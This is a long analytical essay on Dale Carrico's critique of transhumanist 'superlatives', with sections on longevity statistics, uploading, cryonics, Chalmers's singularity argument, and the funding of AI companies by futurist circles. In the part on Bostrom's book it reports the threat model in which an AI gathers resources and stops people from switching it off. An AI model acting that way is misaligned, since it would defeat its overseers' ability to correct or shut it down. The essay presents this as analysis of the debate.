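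The divergence does not depend on the projection. Among men born between 1912 and 1915, those in the bottom half had 27 per cent higher odds of dying at ages 60 to 64 than those in the top half. Among men born between 1936 and 1938 the difference was 84 per cent, and Waldron observed all of those deaths. Later work also found a divergence, though estimates of its size differ. *This Trend Has Important Implications for Social Security's Full Retirement Age* (Munnell 2025) reports newer figures from the programme's actuaries, in which the top fifth of men gained more than twice as much as the bottom fifth between those born in 1930 and those born in 1960.

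Carrico was therefore right about lower-paid workers but not about "people who work for a living" in general, because the better-paid half of Waldron's workers gained more than the average that the advocates quoted.

The part about quoting futurologists is weaker, because Carrico named no senator and cited no speech. Simpson relied on a figure from the 1930s, and the stronger case relied on government life tables. The Incidental Economist's *Subtleties of life expectancy* then used Waldron's figures against Simpson. Both sides argued about who was living longer and what pensions they were owed, which is the worldly kind of argument Carrico wanted. The advocates mistakenly applied an average to everyone, which people can do without hoping to live forever. The example supports his distinction between progress and destiny much better than his claim that superlongevity guides the mainstream.

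### What would count as evidence

Carrico usually cited similarities between the fringe and the mainstream as evidence. He defended this method by analogy in *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (Amor Mundi, 2007). Extreme writers, he argued, state plainly what moderate ones leave vague, so reading the novelist Ayn Rand and the anarcho-capitalist David Friedman helps one understand free-market policy even if the officials who carry it out have never read them.

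Reading extreme writers is a good way to form a hypothesis, but likeness alone cannot confirm it, because two ways of talking may resemble each other by accident or because they share a source. Rand's case is persuasive partly because there is also a direct link through Alan Greenspan, who belonged to her circle as a young economist and later chaired the US Federal Reserve for eighteen years. Carrico's claim has another weakness. He said in advance that mainstream speakers would disown the three goals, so their denials cannot count against it, and he needs some other result that could.

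In Kant's original sense, a regulative idea guides what inquirers do next, so one test is to examine decisions where the superlative goal and the worldly one call for different steps. A health ministry might have to choose between supplying cheap blood-pressure drugs to people who have none and funding research into slowing ageing. If ministries kept choosing the research, and defended it with talk of limitless gains when the drugs would plainly save more lives, that would be evidence that the idea of superlongevity was guiding them. If they usually bought the drugs, or funded the research for its expected returns, that would be evidence against it.

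The pension figures allow a small test. If the idea of superlongevity guided the officials who forecast lifespans, their projections should show life expectancy rising faster than before. Instead, the trustees expected progress to slow. In their table, men's life expectancy at 65 rises by 4.8 years in the 67 years from 1940 to 2007, but is projected to rise by only 4.2 years in the 78 years to 2085. This counts against Carrico because the forecast is central to his own example, though it is only one forecast from one agency.

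Another test could be how believers respond to failed promises. An ordinary forecast should lose support when it fails, but believers in an ideal should replace each broken promise with a similar one. Carrico's list of failures suggests this pattern, but he chose his cases knowing how they had turned out. A fair test would select promises without regard to whether they came true, then record what the same speakers said afterwards.

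In the 2013 essay, Carrico also recommended tracing influence through people and money, since transhumanism has organisations and funders as well as texts. He gave Bostrom's successive institutes as an example. A working paper by Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, takes this approach and argues that transhumanists brought their aims into research and policy agendas by recasting them as humanitarian. Such a history can show that ideas moved from the fringe to the centre, which is a different claim from saying that they shaped the centre all along.

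Open statements of the three goals are the easiest evidence to collect, and they both support and weaken Carrico's critique. He expected respectable people to be embarrassed by the goals, but from 2024 heads of AI companies promised superintelligence and abundance in essays under their own names. This bears out his sense that the fringe was worth watching. But for those speakers at least, the goals had changed from silent ideals into announced plans, which other people can check.

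## The defenders' replies, 2007 to 2014

Carrico published most of his critique on a blog with open comments, where the people he criticised replied. Giulio Prisco, Michael Anissimov and Lincoln Cannon were among those who answered him, but they defended different positions. Prisco thought the predictions followed from a scientific view of the world. Anissimov embraced the three goals by name. Cannon dropped the superlatives and defended transhumanism without them.

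### Minds as machines

*Giulio Prisco on The Turing Church* (Danaylov, 2012) describes Prisco as an Italian physicist and computer scientist who started his career at CERN and became a senior manager at the European Space Agency. We know his 2007 defence of superlativity through Carrico, who quoted its central passage at length in a reply published by the IEET.

Prisco assumed that nothing is supernatural, so science can in principle analyse everything. He inferred that bodies and minds are very complex machines, and that people could in principle learn their blueprint, copy it and improve it. He also assumed that he is the information encoded in his brain, because he could not see what else he might be and thought any other view mystical. If both assumptions hold, engineers could one day move a person onto hardware that outlasts a brain, a process enthusiasts call uploading. Prisco expected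 this by the end of the twenty-first century or during the next.

Carrico replied that something can be natural without being a machine, because people devise machines and nobody devised the organisms and physical forces that scientists study. In his view, calling the body a machine assumes the conclusion, because it invites people to suppose that someone could devise a better one. He also objected that information always needs a physical carrier, and that Prisco had not specified whether the information he meant was his memories, his dispositions, or whatever would let a model of him fool an outside observer.

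Carrico is right about the word, but Prisco's argument doesn't need it. He only needs to claim that people could build something that does what a brain does. Whether that is enough depends on what he wants from the copy. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated calculator does add. Solving problems seems to be like adding, since a proof is correct whatever produced it, but being a particular person may be more like being wet. Prisco's reasoning therefore supports the idea of intelligent machines fairly well, but gives much less support to his hope of living on inside one.

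Carrico nearly conceded the part about intelligence. In Amor Mundi (2009) he described life and intelligence as natural phenomena, open in principle to analysis. In Amor Mundi's *miniscule probabilities* (2008) he left open whether consciousness could exist in a radically different material, but insisted that this was no comfort to would-be uploaders. A commenter there pointed out that artificial minds equal to human ones would have large social effects whether or not a copy was the same person as the original. Carrico answered that nobody denied this and that his subject had been uploading. That is fair, but it means his answer to Prisco does not address the singularity prediction.

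Carrico has the stronger argument on personal identity. Prisco treated every alternative to his view as mysticism, but the idea that a person is a living body is not mystical. In *The Machine in the Ghost*, the theologians Burdett and Leung turn the accusation on transhumanists, arguing that those who reject the supernatural bring it back by treating information as a realm apart from the physical world.

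Chalmers offered a better argument for survival in his 2010 paper on the singularity. He imagined surgeons replacing one per cent of a person's brain each month with circuits that do the same work. After a hundred months no biological brain remains, yet it is hard to name a month in which the person died. The information always has a carrier, so Carrico's point about carriers does not apply. The weakness is that small steps can add up to a large change, just as removing grains one at a time eventually destroys a heap of sand, although no single grain makes the difference. Chalmers was also less confident that a person would survive if the copying happened all at once.

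### Any chance above zero

Prisco did not expect uploading in his lifetime, so he signed up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. He reasoned that "any finite probability is better than zero".

In his 2008 post, Carrico denied that uploading and technological immortality had a finite probability. He called them impossible, not just improbable, because consciousness depends on the body that carries it out, and life is a fragile process in a demanding environment. The same commenter compared this to declaring the atomic bomb impossible because "atom" means indivisible. The comparison is unfair, since Carrico relied on a claim about living things rather than the meaning of a word, but he proved less than he thought. Suppose medicine abolished ageing and left everyone with a one in a thousand chance of dying each year, roughly the risk an American runs in their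 twenties. The average life would last a thousand years, and fewer than one person in a hundred would reach five thousand. Nobody would be immortal, but human finitude does not rule out lives that long.

Prisco's rule is poor even if the chance is real, because it accepts every chance above zero. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. Freethought Blogs' *How to live forever* (2015) calls the case for cryonics a version of that wager, and suggests that a tiny chance would equally justify spinning three times while reciting the Lord's Prayer backwards.

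Whether cryonics is worth its price depends on the chance of revival. Around 2012, Alcor, a leading American cryonics organisation, charged $80,000 to preserve a head. At the time, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $9 million when it judged safety rules. By that standard, the purchase makes sense if the chance of revival is better than about one in 110. Someone who thinks a revived life would be worth ten times as much can accept a chance of one in 1,100.

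In *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal's Wager*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a supporter puts the chance that cryonics will succeed at about one in four, and would give up on it if the chance were below one in a thousand. This is a better argument than Prisco's because evidence could change its conclusion.

The evidence for cryonics is thin so far. In Amor Mundi (2013) a defender of cryonics described it as experimental medicine with no necessary link to transhumanism, and cited the Brain Preservation Foundation, a group that some neuroscientists support. Carrico answered that cryonics as a route to immortality has no existing application. The foundation later awarded prizes to a company that had preserved the fine wiring of a rabbit's brain and then a pig's, using a chemical fixative that prevents the tissue from ever living again. The method could help only someone who accepts Prisco's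 premise that a person is information.

Prisco also told Carrico that such distant prospects did not affect his judgement of present matters such as healthcare or network security. In *Superlative Church* (Amor Mundi, 2007), Carrico thought this impossible, and blamed faith in AI for the intrusive word-processor features that Lanier had complained about. Prisco replied that he hated such features and always turned them off, although he was confident that real AI would come relatively soon. Carrico took the remark about AI as proof of his point, but Prisco's dislike of the features was a counterexample to it.

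Prisco's claim is weaker for cryonics, since he had let a distant prospect decide how he spent money, though the money was his own. Carrico worried more about public budgets, and he mentioned one case that can be checked, the argument over what "nanotechnology" should mean when governments fund it. Enthusiasts wanted the word to cover molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products molecule by molecule. American lawmakers considered a study of that idea for the nanotechnology act of 2003, but the final text instead ordered a study of molecular self-assembly, a more modest subject.

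### Ordinary aims pursued further

A few years later Michael Anissimov adopted the three terms that Carrico had meant as criticism, calling them "a perfect summary of what we want and need". Anissimov was a blogger who worked for the Singularity Institute, a small organisation devoted to making superintelligence safe. Carrico quoted part of Anissimov's post, and Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance* reproduces more of it.

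Anissimov proposed a method for each goal. Researchers would achieve superlongevity by finding the causes of ageing and countering them at the molecular level faster than they did damage. Superabundance would come from programmable machines that build copies of themselves from common materials. Superintelligence might take decades or longer. He called all three "seemingly inevitable" if civilisation continued to progress. He asked "why not try?" while giving no guarantee that they would arrive in his lifetime.

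Carrico answered on Amor Mundi that if Anissimov only meant better medicine, software and manufacturing, then almost everyone already agreed with him and nobody needed a movement to say so. If he meant something at odds with the work of doctors and engineers, he could not claim credit for their work on its behalf. Carrico added that hearing that medicine will one day deliver superlongevity does not help anyone trying to solve a particular medical problem. He concluded that the three terms were not really goals, and that people repeated them mainly to show they belonged to a group.

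The dilemma leaves out a common case, where people share an aim but disagree about how far to take it, and that disagreement changes the work. In the 1960s everyone in public health wanted less smallpox, but the World Health Organization's member states voted narrowly to aim for none. Health workers then had to find every outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, whereas earlier programmes had mostly vaccinated as many people as possible. The last natural case occurred in 1977. The organisation also tried to eradicate malaria, but failed. Ceylon cut its malaria cases to 17 in 1963, relaxed its efforts, and had hundreds of thousands by the end of the decade. An extreme version of an ordinary aim can therefore be a real goal, and can also do harm when it fails.

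The smallpox eradication campaign began with a working vaccine, and some countries had already eliminated the disease. Anissimov had nothing comparable for ageing, but there was a serious proposal between his position and Carrico's. In 2006 four scientists led by the demographer S. Jay Olshansky asked for $3 billion a year to research slowing ageing by about seven years. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so success would nearly halve the risk at every age. In Amor Mundi's *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a commenter called "Utilitarian" suggested that bold talk of long life might help such moderate proposals, much as activists had changed research priorities for cancer and HIV. Carrico thought that talk of "playing God" had frightened funders away, but neither of them gave figures.

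Some of Anissimov's other aims do fall on the second side of the dilemma. The New Atlantis, a journal whose blog criticised transhumanism, reported that he found it "unacceptable" that rifle bullets severely damage human tissue. Surgeons want to repair the wounds, and governments may want fewer rifles, but making the body bulletproof is not a goal of any existing branch of medicine. Building a machine that surpasses people in every field was likewise a different project from fixing faults in office software. Carrico was right to separate the two, but wrong to treat a different project as an unscientific one, because researchers can take up a new aim and test their progress toward it.

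In the comments, Anissimov asked Carrico how talk of friendly AI could help "incumbent interests", which he took to mean oil companies and military contractors. Carrico replied that he had explained this many times and saw no point in repeating it. The question deserved an answer because it concerned the charge that most needed evidence. Anissimov then argued that the groups had "limited influence and limited funds", and that their philosophy, if hollow, was unlikely to spread. But hollow philosophies can spread, as the long popularity of astrology shows.

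### Transhumanism without superlatives

Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, accepted more of the critique than the others did. In 2008 he agreed with Carrico that nobody will ever experience an absolute superlative, and added that nobody experiences absolute finitude either. In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, Cannon (2009) went further, calling superlativity nonsensical and harmful in practice, but he denied that transhumanism depended on it. Carrico had suggested that without the exaggerations transhumanism would amount to his own politics of universal healthcare and free choice. Cannon answered that some theologies describe gods who are still progressing, and that transhumanists too could hope for continual improvement without final perfection.

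Cannon is right on this point. A person can favour using technology to extend human abilities, expect there always to be another limit, and promise nothing about immortality. He also disagrees with Carrico about finitude less than it seems, because a god who is still learning does not yet know everything, and Carrico needed only the claim that every being remains limited and fallible. One commenter who leaned toward the transhumanists reduced Carrico's critique to the slogan that "you cannot escape finitude, error, or politics", which Cannon could have agreed with.

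Cannon showed that transhumanism can do without superlatives, but many transhumanists have kept them. The philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, still builds his programme around three. In HedWeb's *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*, he replaces abundance with happiness and suggests that recent AI could bring a "triple-S" civilisation within reach later this century.

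Cannon also explained what would hold a more modest movement together. He thought the features that Carrico called cult-like make some ideologies more powerful than others, and he bet that something like transhumanism or Mormonism would outlast any outlook expressed in "eloquent moderation". Carrico had charged that superlative talk encourages groups built on faith. Cannon agreed that faith was the source of their strength, but the two differed over whether that was good. Openly calling a movement religious does avoid Carrico's main complaint, since he said he objected to religion only when it was presented as science. But he also objected to moral movements that try to prevail over politics, and a movement whose members hope it will outlast its rivals may well do that.

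### What a resemblance to religion proves

Critics since Noble had compared the singularity with Christian salvation, and the comparison is still common. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds six stages in millenarian belief, the expectation that a catastrophe will usher in a perfect world, and matches each to a claim about AI. The stages are a fallen present (bodies are flawed), a prophecy (intelligent machines will free people from their bodies), a time of trials (jobs vanish), a threat to everyone's survival (a badly designed superintelligence may kill everyone), an intervention (a few researchers prevent this), and utopia (abundance follows). Thelot concludes from the similarity that warnings about superintelligence matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties.

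The conclusion does not follow, because the six stages also fit climate science, and carbon dioxide does trap heat. In the climate version, people pollute the atmosphere, scientists warn of the danger, heatwaves and floods arrive, civilisation is at risk, new energy sources intervene, and a stable climate returns.

Commenting on *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), a post on Carrico's blog Amor Mundi, Nick Tarleton accepted that claims which sound religious are usually false, but wrote that reality "is under no obligation" to fit the rule. Another commenter, "Utilitarian", observed that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons, so we can learn which works only by examining what is in the bottle. People have also used religious language about real machines. General Thomas Farrell, who watched the first atomic test in 1945, wrote that the roar made the observers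 feel blasphemous for tampering with forces "heretofore reserved to The Almighty".

Tarleton's concession still matters, since a rule that usually works is evidence. Thelot cites a list of more than two hundred failed predictions of the end of the world. A standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened in 200 trials gives about one in 202. But nobody could survive to list a correct prediction of human extinction, so the list would look the same however large that danger was. The estimate also assumes that a forecast based on computer hardware belongs with forecasts based on scripture. The record is a reason to start out sceptical, and technical evidence is then needed to change the estimate.

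The comparison is more useful for understanding how particular people hold the belief. In 2007 Prisco told Carrico that he did not believe in anything and was merely "reasonably confident" about some outcomes. Within five years he had helped to found the Turing Church, and dw2's *super technology and a possible renaissance of religion* (2012) quotes his essay "Yes, I am a believer", which says that gods will exist in the future and may be able to affect their past, which is our present. The same blog post recalls that Kurzweil, asked in a documentary whether God exists, answered "not yet". In *The Cosmic Visions of the Turing Church*, Prisco said that a strong religion has to offer the resurrection of dead relatives as well as immortality, and that he wanted to base this hope on science. Carrico had read Prisco correctly, but that is not evidence about computers.

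Prisco seemed to bear out Carrico's warning about identity politics when he compared Carrico's hostility to the homophobia of political groups that exclude gay members. He said he meant only that a person's private views on unrelated matters should not shut them out of politics. Corwin, who was sympathetic to transhumanism, replied that she knew of nobody who had been beaten up for believing in it, and that most transhumanists were well off. Prisco's reaction is weaker evidence for Carrico's warning than it looks, because Carrico's constant talk of a "robot cult" would have offended people who had no identity at stake. Transhumanists also used religious labels dismissively, and The New Atlantis accused Anissimov of intellectual laziness for calling an argument "religious".

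A fairer test for a closed sect is whether informed outsiders find its claims plausible. On Amor Mundi, Carrico quoted the physicist Richard Jones, who thought transhumanists did not realise how few informed people outside their circles believed in the full vision of molecular manufacturing. Jones also thought AGI needed conceptual breakthroughs that nobody could predict. "Utilitarian" said he would pay for a professional survey of AI researchers like those conducted on global warming.

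Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out such a survey in 2012 and 2013. About 170 people replied, roughly 30% of those asked. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Some respondents had attended conferences on AGI and were likely to favour the idea, but the 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers also gave a 50% chance by 2050. Those outsiders did not treat human-level AI as a sect's fantasy, though they may have thought differently about molecular manufacturing, which is a reason to judge Carrico's three goals separately.

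### Chalmers's premises

Carrico's opponents complained most often that he would not discuss whether the predictions were true. In Amor Mundi's *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* (2007), one commenter said he already knew the singularity idea would be dangerous if it were false, and wanted to hear why it was false. Carrico granted there that molecular manufacturing was logically possible, but asked "So what?", since countless other things are too. He told the commenter "Utilitarian" that he would not discuss whether superintelligence was feasible until its advocates knew what "intelligent" meant.

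In his 2010 paper, Chalmers took up the question Carrico had declined to address, and defended each of the three premises of his argument. He allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for the steps after it.

Chalmers gave two main arguments that people will build human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so people will eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation that behaves like a brain will be as intelligent as one. The second is that evolution, a process with no understanding, produced human intelligence, so people, who can understand what they are building, should be able to produce it too. A critic can deny that a computer can reproduce what neurons do, or point out that evolution took billions of years and involved vast numbers of organisms. Carrico's objection about consciousness does not affect either argument,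 because Chalmers requires only that the machines behave intelligently.

Chalmers argued that human-level AI would lead to something better if engineers built it by an "extendible method", one that gives better results when people improve it. Ordinary parents produce human-level intelligence, but they cannot produce superhuman children by trying harder. AI builders might be stuck in the same way if they could only copy a brain exactly. Learning programs, by contrast, can improve when engineers give them more data or faster hardware. This has turned out to be the strongest part of his argument, since engineers reached today's systems by extending a method.

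The last step, to machines vastly beyond people, is the most doubtful. It depends on a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor ten per cent more intelligent, intelligence doubles in about eight generations and grows a hundredfold in 49. Chalmers listed diminishing returns among the possible obstacles, and an argument from definitions cannot show whether they will occur.

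The phrase "ten per cent more intelligent" also raises Carrico's question about what "intelligent" means. Chalmers conceded that there may be no single quantity called intelligence. His argument needs only some ability that improves itself, such as skill at designing AI, and a correlation between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific discovery, so it can be stated without the word "intelligence". The correlation can't be taken for granted, since chess programs overtook the world champion in 1997 without becoming good at anything else. But researchers can test it, and Chalmers's argument is a better answer to Carrico than any he received on his blog.

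Chalmers's defeaters included disasters, human choices, obstacles in the nature of intelligence and shortages of resources. He reported discussing with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point whether the government would try to prevent the creation of advanced AI. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop it first. Vinge had presented similar reasoning as proof that no one could stop the singularity, but Chalmers presented it as one group's guess about what governments would do, a guess that other governments could prove wrong by making an agreement.

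None of these steps depends on who gains from the conclusion, and readers can examine every premise for themselves. But the phrase "absent defeaters" makes Chalmers's argument hard to refute. If no superintelligence appeared for three hundred years, a defender could still look for a defeater to blame. Chalmers committed himself more firmly in a note, saying he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

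The argument also supports only the prediction of superintelligence, not the long life or abundance that singularitarians promised, and Chalmers thought the outcome might be very bad.

### Describing the future to a democracy

Carrico wanted everyone affected by a technology to have a say in it. His opponents answered that people can decide only about futures that someone has described to them. Tarleton thought it safer to deliberate a little about a technology before dismissing it, and a commenter in the same 2007 thread asked what year the public should have started discussing nuclear weapons.

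The history of the atomic bomb raises a hard question for Carrico about when the public should debate a technology. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had read it, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, in the same month that Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed talk of atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After the discovery of fission in December 1938, scientists published enough for newspapers to speculate about a bomb, but wartime secrecy soon ended the discussion. Most citizens learned of the weapon when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. If there was a good time for public debate, it was 1939 or earlier, when a respectable expert could still have called the subject a fantasy.

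Carrico accepted part of this, telling "Utilitarian" that he did not object "in the least" to democratic deliberation about risks, including risks to human existence. He objected to warnings that served the police and the military. He also thought that people learn foresight by working together on present problems, because solving them gives people experience they can use on later ones. That is true of gradual problems, but experience with conventional bombs had not prepared anyone to decide about atomic ones.

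Jones raised a better objection, which Carrico quoted with approval. He worried that transhumanists had only one fixed vision of the future, not that they let their imaginations run wild. Wells's novel has the same limitation, since its atomic war leads to a world government as if no other peace were possible. Voters who hear about a single future can only welcome or dread it, and to make a choice they need several, including some in which people decline to build the machine. Chalmers's list of defeaters supplies a few.

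Citizens have made such a choice at least once while the danger was still hypothetical. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which biologists move genes between organisms. Scientists had warned that this might create new diseases. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, to study them. After months of hearings the board recommended letting the work proceed under stricter rules than the national ones, and the council agreed in early 1977. The board could do this because scientists had described the danger in advance, as Tarleton would have wished. It also had a particular laboratory to approve or refuse, whereas in 2007 the Singularitarians had none to put before a council.

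## Futurist ideas reach the AI companies, 2010 to 2024

In 2009 Carrico wrote that the groups preparing for the singularity were not serious organisations, that their thinkers had no standing in science, and that their projects had no serious grant money. He made a partial exception for Nick Bostrom, whom he found genial and often interesting. His description was broadly right at the time. By 2024 three companies that had taken early money from these circles were among the world's leading developers of AI, and Demis Hassabis, a founder of one of them, had shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

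### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist and game designer, spoke there in August 2010, as did Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand. They were setting up DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI, which few ordinary investors would fund. Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who invested after Hassabis got him talking about chess at a party in Thiel's California mansion. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, as other early backers, and puts Thiel's gifts to the Singularity Institute at more than $1.6 million.

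The link between the conference and the money is well established, but the founders differed in how far they shared the ideas. Legg clearly shared them. He had worked for Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher from the Extropian circle, and had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book Goertzel was editing. In 2011 he told LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", and gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028. Hassabis later recalled that he had needed a backer crazy enough to fund an AGI company, and the summit seems to have been a good place to look for one. He later adopted the vocabulary, and in 2026 he placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

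Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI because he considered it dangerous. A warning about superintelligence thus led him to help fund an attempt to build it, and the same thing soon happened on a larger scale.

### Bostrom's book and the founding of OpenAI

Bostrom, who by then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, set out the warning in academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He avoided the word "singularity" because of its techno-utopian connotations. He argued that a machine could combine high intelligence with almost any final goal, so intelligence does not guarantee decent aims. Almost any goal would also give a machine reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. If one machine pulled far ahead of its rivals, nobody could correct it. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might then use up everything people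 need to live, without any hostility toward them. Bostrom concluded that doom was the default outcome unless somebody worked out in advance how to control such a machine.

Bostrom's treatment of speed improved on Good's. He wrote the rate at which intelligence grows as the effort put into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance. If the machine does most of the work, effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. In that case, if recalcitrance stays constant, every doubling of intelligence takes the same time. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed argument that Chalmers traced to Solomonoff and Yudkowsky. If recalcitrance rises with the cube of intelligence, each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before, and there is no explosion. Bostrom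 thought a fast rise more likely than a slow one, but he had no measurements of recalcitrance to support this.

Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014. The following February Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December. Altman was making Vinge's argument that a ban only lets someone else get there first, but a good deal of ordinary rivalry was also involved.

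Altman's statements from before OpenAI existed, some of them private, make this the best-documented link between the movement and a company. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He was teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted the work to stop, so the remark is weaker evidence, but it agrees with the earlier evidence. Bostrom had also proposed that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that AGI will benefit "all of humanity". Many people have used such phrases, so the similarity would be weak evidence of influence if Altman had not praised Bostrom's book.

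### Who paid

Effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good with limited resources, at first gave mainly to charities for the global poor. In the 2010s some of them decided that preventing an AI catastrophe would do more good. Their largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The table compares money from people close to these movements with what large technology companies paid later.

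| Company | Early money from people close to the movements | Later money from large companies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Investments by Thiel, Musk and Tallinn | Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million |
| OpenAI | $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 | Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019 and a reported $10 billion in 2023 |
| Anthropic | Most of its first $704 million, including $500 million from FTX | Amazon and Google promised up to $6 billion in 2023 |

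OpenAI's founders and their friends pledged $1 billion in 2015, but the company later said that donors gave the non-profit only about $135 million. Open Philanthropy's grant made up more than a fifth of those donations and came with a board seat. Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was over thirty times as large as the grant. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and about 70 per cent of its first $704 million came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023.

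These sums support the claim that, at the start, people close to the movements paid when few others would, and that large companies later paid for the expansion. Other links are much looser. For example, Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant under Musk's company xAI, but by its own description Open Philanthropy gave the money to the Center for AI Safety, a charity whose director advises xAI, and none of it went to xAI.

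### The TESCREAL paper

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team until a dispute over a paper on large language models ended her job there in 2020. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Émile Torres, a philosopher, was a "true believer" in longtermism and spoke at Bostrom's institute before turning against the movement around 2019, according to Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, Gebru and Torres asked why so many companies treat AGI as an obvious goal. They traced the goal to seven overlapping outlooks, whose initials make up the acronym.

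| Outlook | Central idea | Landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to surpass human biological limits | Julian Huxley's essay, 1957 |
| Extropianism | Expand intelligence, order and lifespan without limit | The magazine *Extropy*, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Prepare for self-improving AI, or bring it about | An Extropian coined "Singularitarian", 1991 |
| Cosmism (modern) | Merge with machines, settle space and remake it | Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
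| Rationalism | Train people to reason better, and apply this to AI | LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Give great weight to effects on the far future | Papers by Oxford philosophers, late 2010s |

Torres explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a discussion with Gebru, that the acronym TESCREAL saved them from listing each person's affiliations. Their main example is Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity and helped to found longtermism. His institute also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

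Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary that shares their paper's title. The first began with Francis Galton in Victorian England, and its supporters tried to improve the population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Supporters of the second, which took shape by the 1990s, hope to use genetic engineering and other technology to improve people within a generation. Gebru and Torres put transhumanism in the second wave and trace it to the first through Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

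Gebru and Torres think the movement to build AGI inherited discriminatory attitudes along with its ideas. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about their paper, repeats their claim that racism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement. Their evidence includes a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s. He repudiated it in 2023 but left it to others to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Their evidence also includes approving citations of Charles Murray, who has argued that genes may partly explain differences in average IQ between races, and a former insider's account of effective altruists who tested a scoring system that deducted points from people with ordinary IQs.

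Torres told Truthdig readers that once one looks for such attitudes they "pop up everywhere". The examples are real and some are ugly, but a search for examples can't establish that an attitude is widespread. That would require surveying the movement and comparing it with, say, other engineers or other philosophers. One quotation also lacks context. Torres's Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, reproduces a passage from a paper in which Bostrom worries that people might evolve to be less intelligent and more fertile. In the same paper, Bostrom noted that test scores had been rising and judged that evolution works too slowly for the danger to matter.

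The claim of descent from eugenics is also stronger for some of the seven ideologies than for others. It is strongest for transhumanism, because some philosophers who defend genetic enhancement freely chosen by parents have called their own position "liberal eugenics". Torres replies that such a programme would restrict freedom in practice. The claim is weak for effective altruism. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post by a supporter, traces that movement to the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who were building on Peter Singer's 1972 argument about famine relief. Torres points out that Singer has defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. That is a reason to examine Singer's ethics, but it does not show that giving to famine relief descends from Galton's eugenics.

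### Does the bundle explain the pursuit of AGI?

The most important claim for the politics of prediction is that the seven outlooks helped cause the race to build AGI. In the 2023 Truthdig article, Torres accepted that Microsoft and Google were after profit but called the outlooks the other, "no less integral", part of the picture. In the later reference article *TESCREAL*, Torres goes further, claiming that the race emerged to fulfil a "cosmic mission" and that the outlooks are among its root causes.

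The goal is older than the bundle. The researchers who named the field of artificial intelligence in 1955 wanted machines that could perform the most advanced human thinking, three decades before the first Extropians. Most of their successors stopped stating this goal after the field lost its funding over failed promises. People close to the bundle, including Legg and Goertzel, revived the goal and gave it a new name. The 2023 version of the claim fits this history well.

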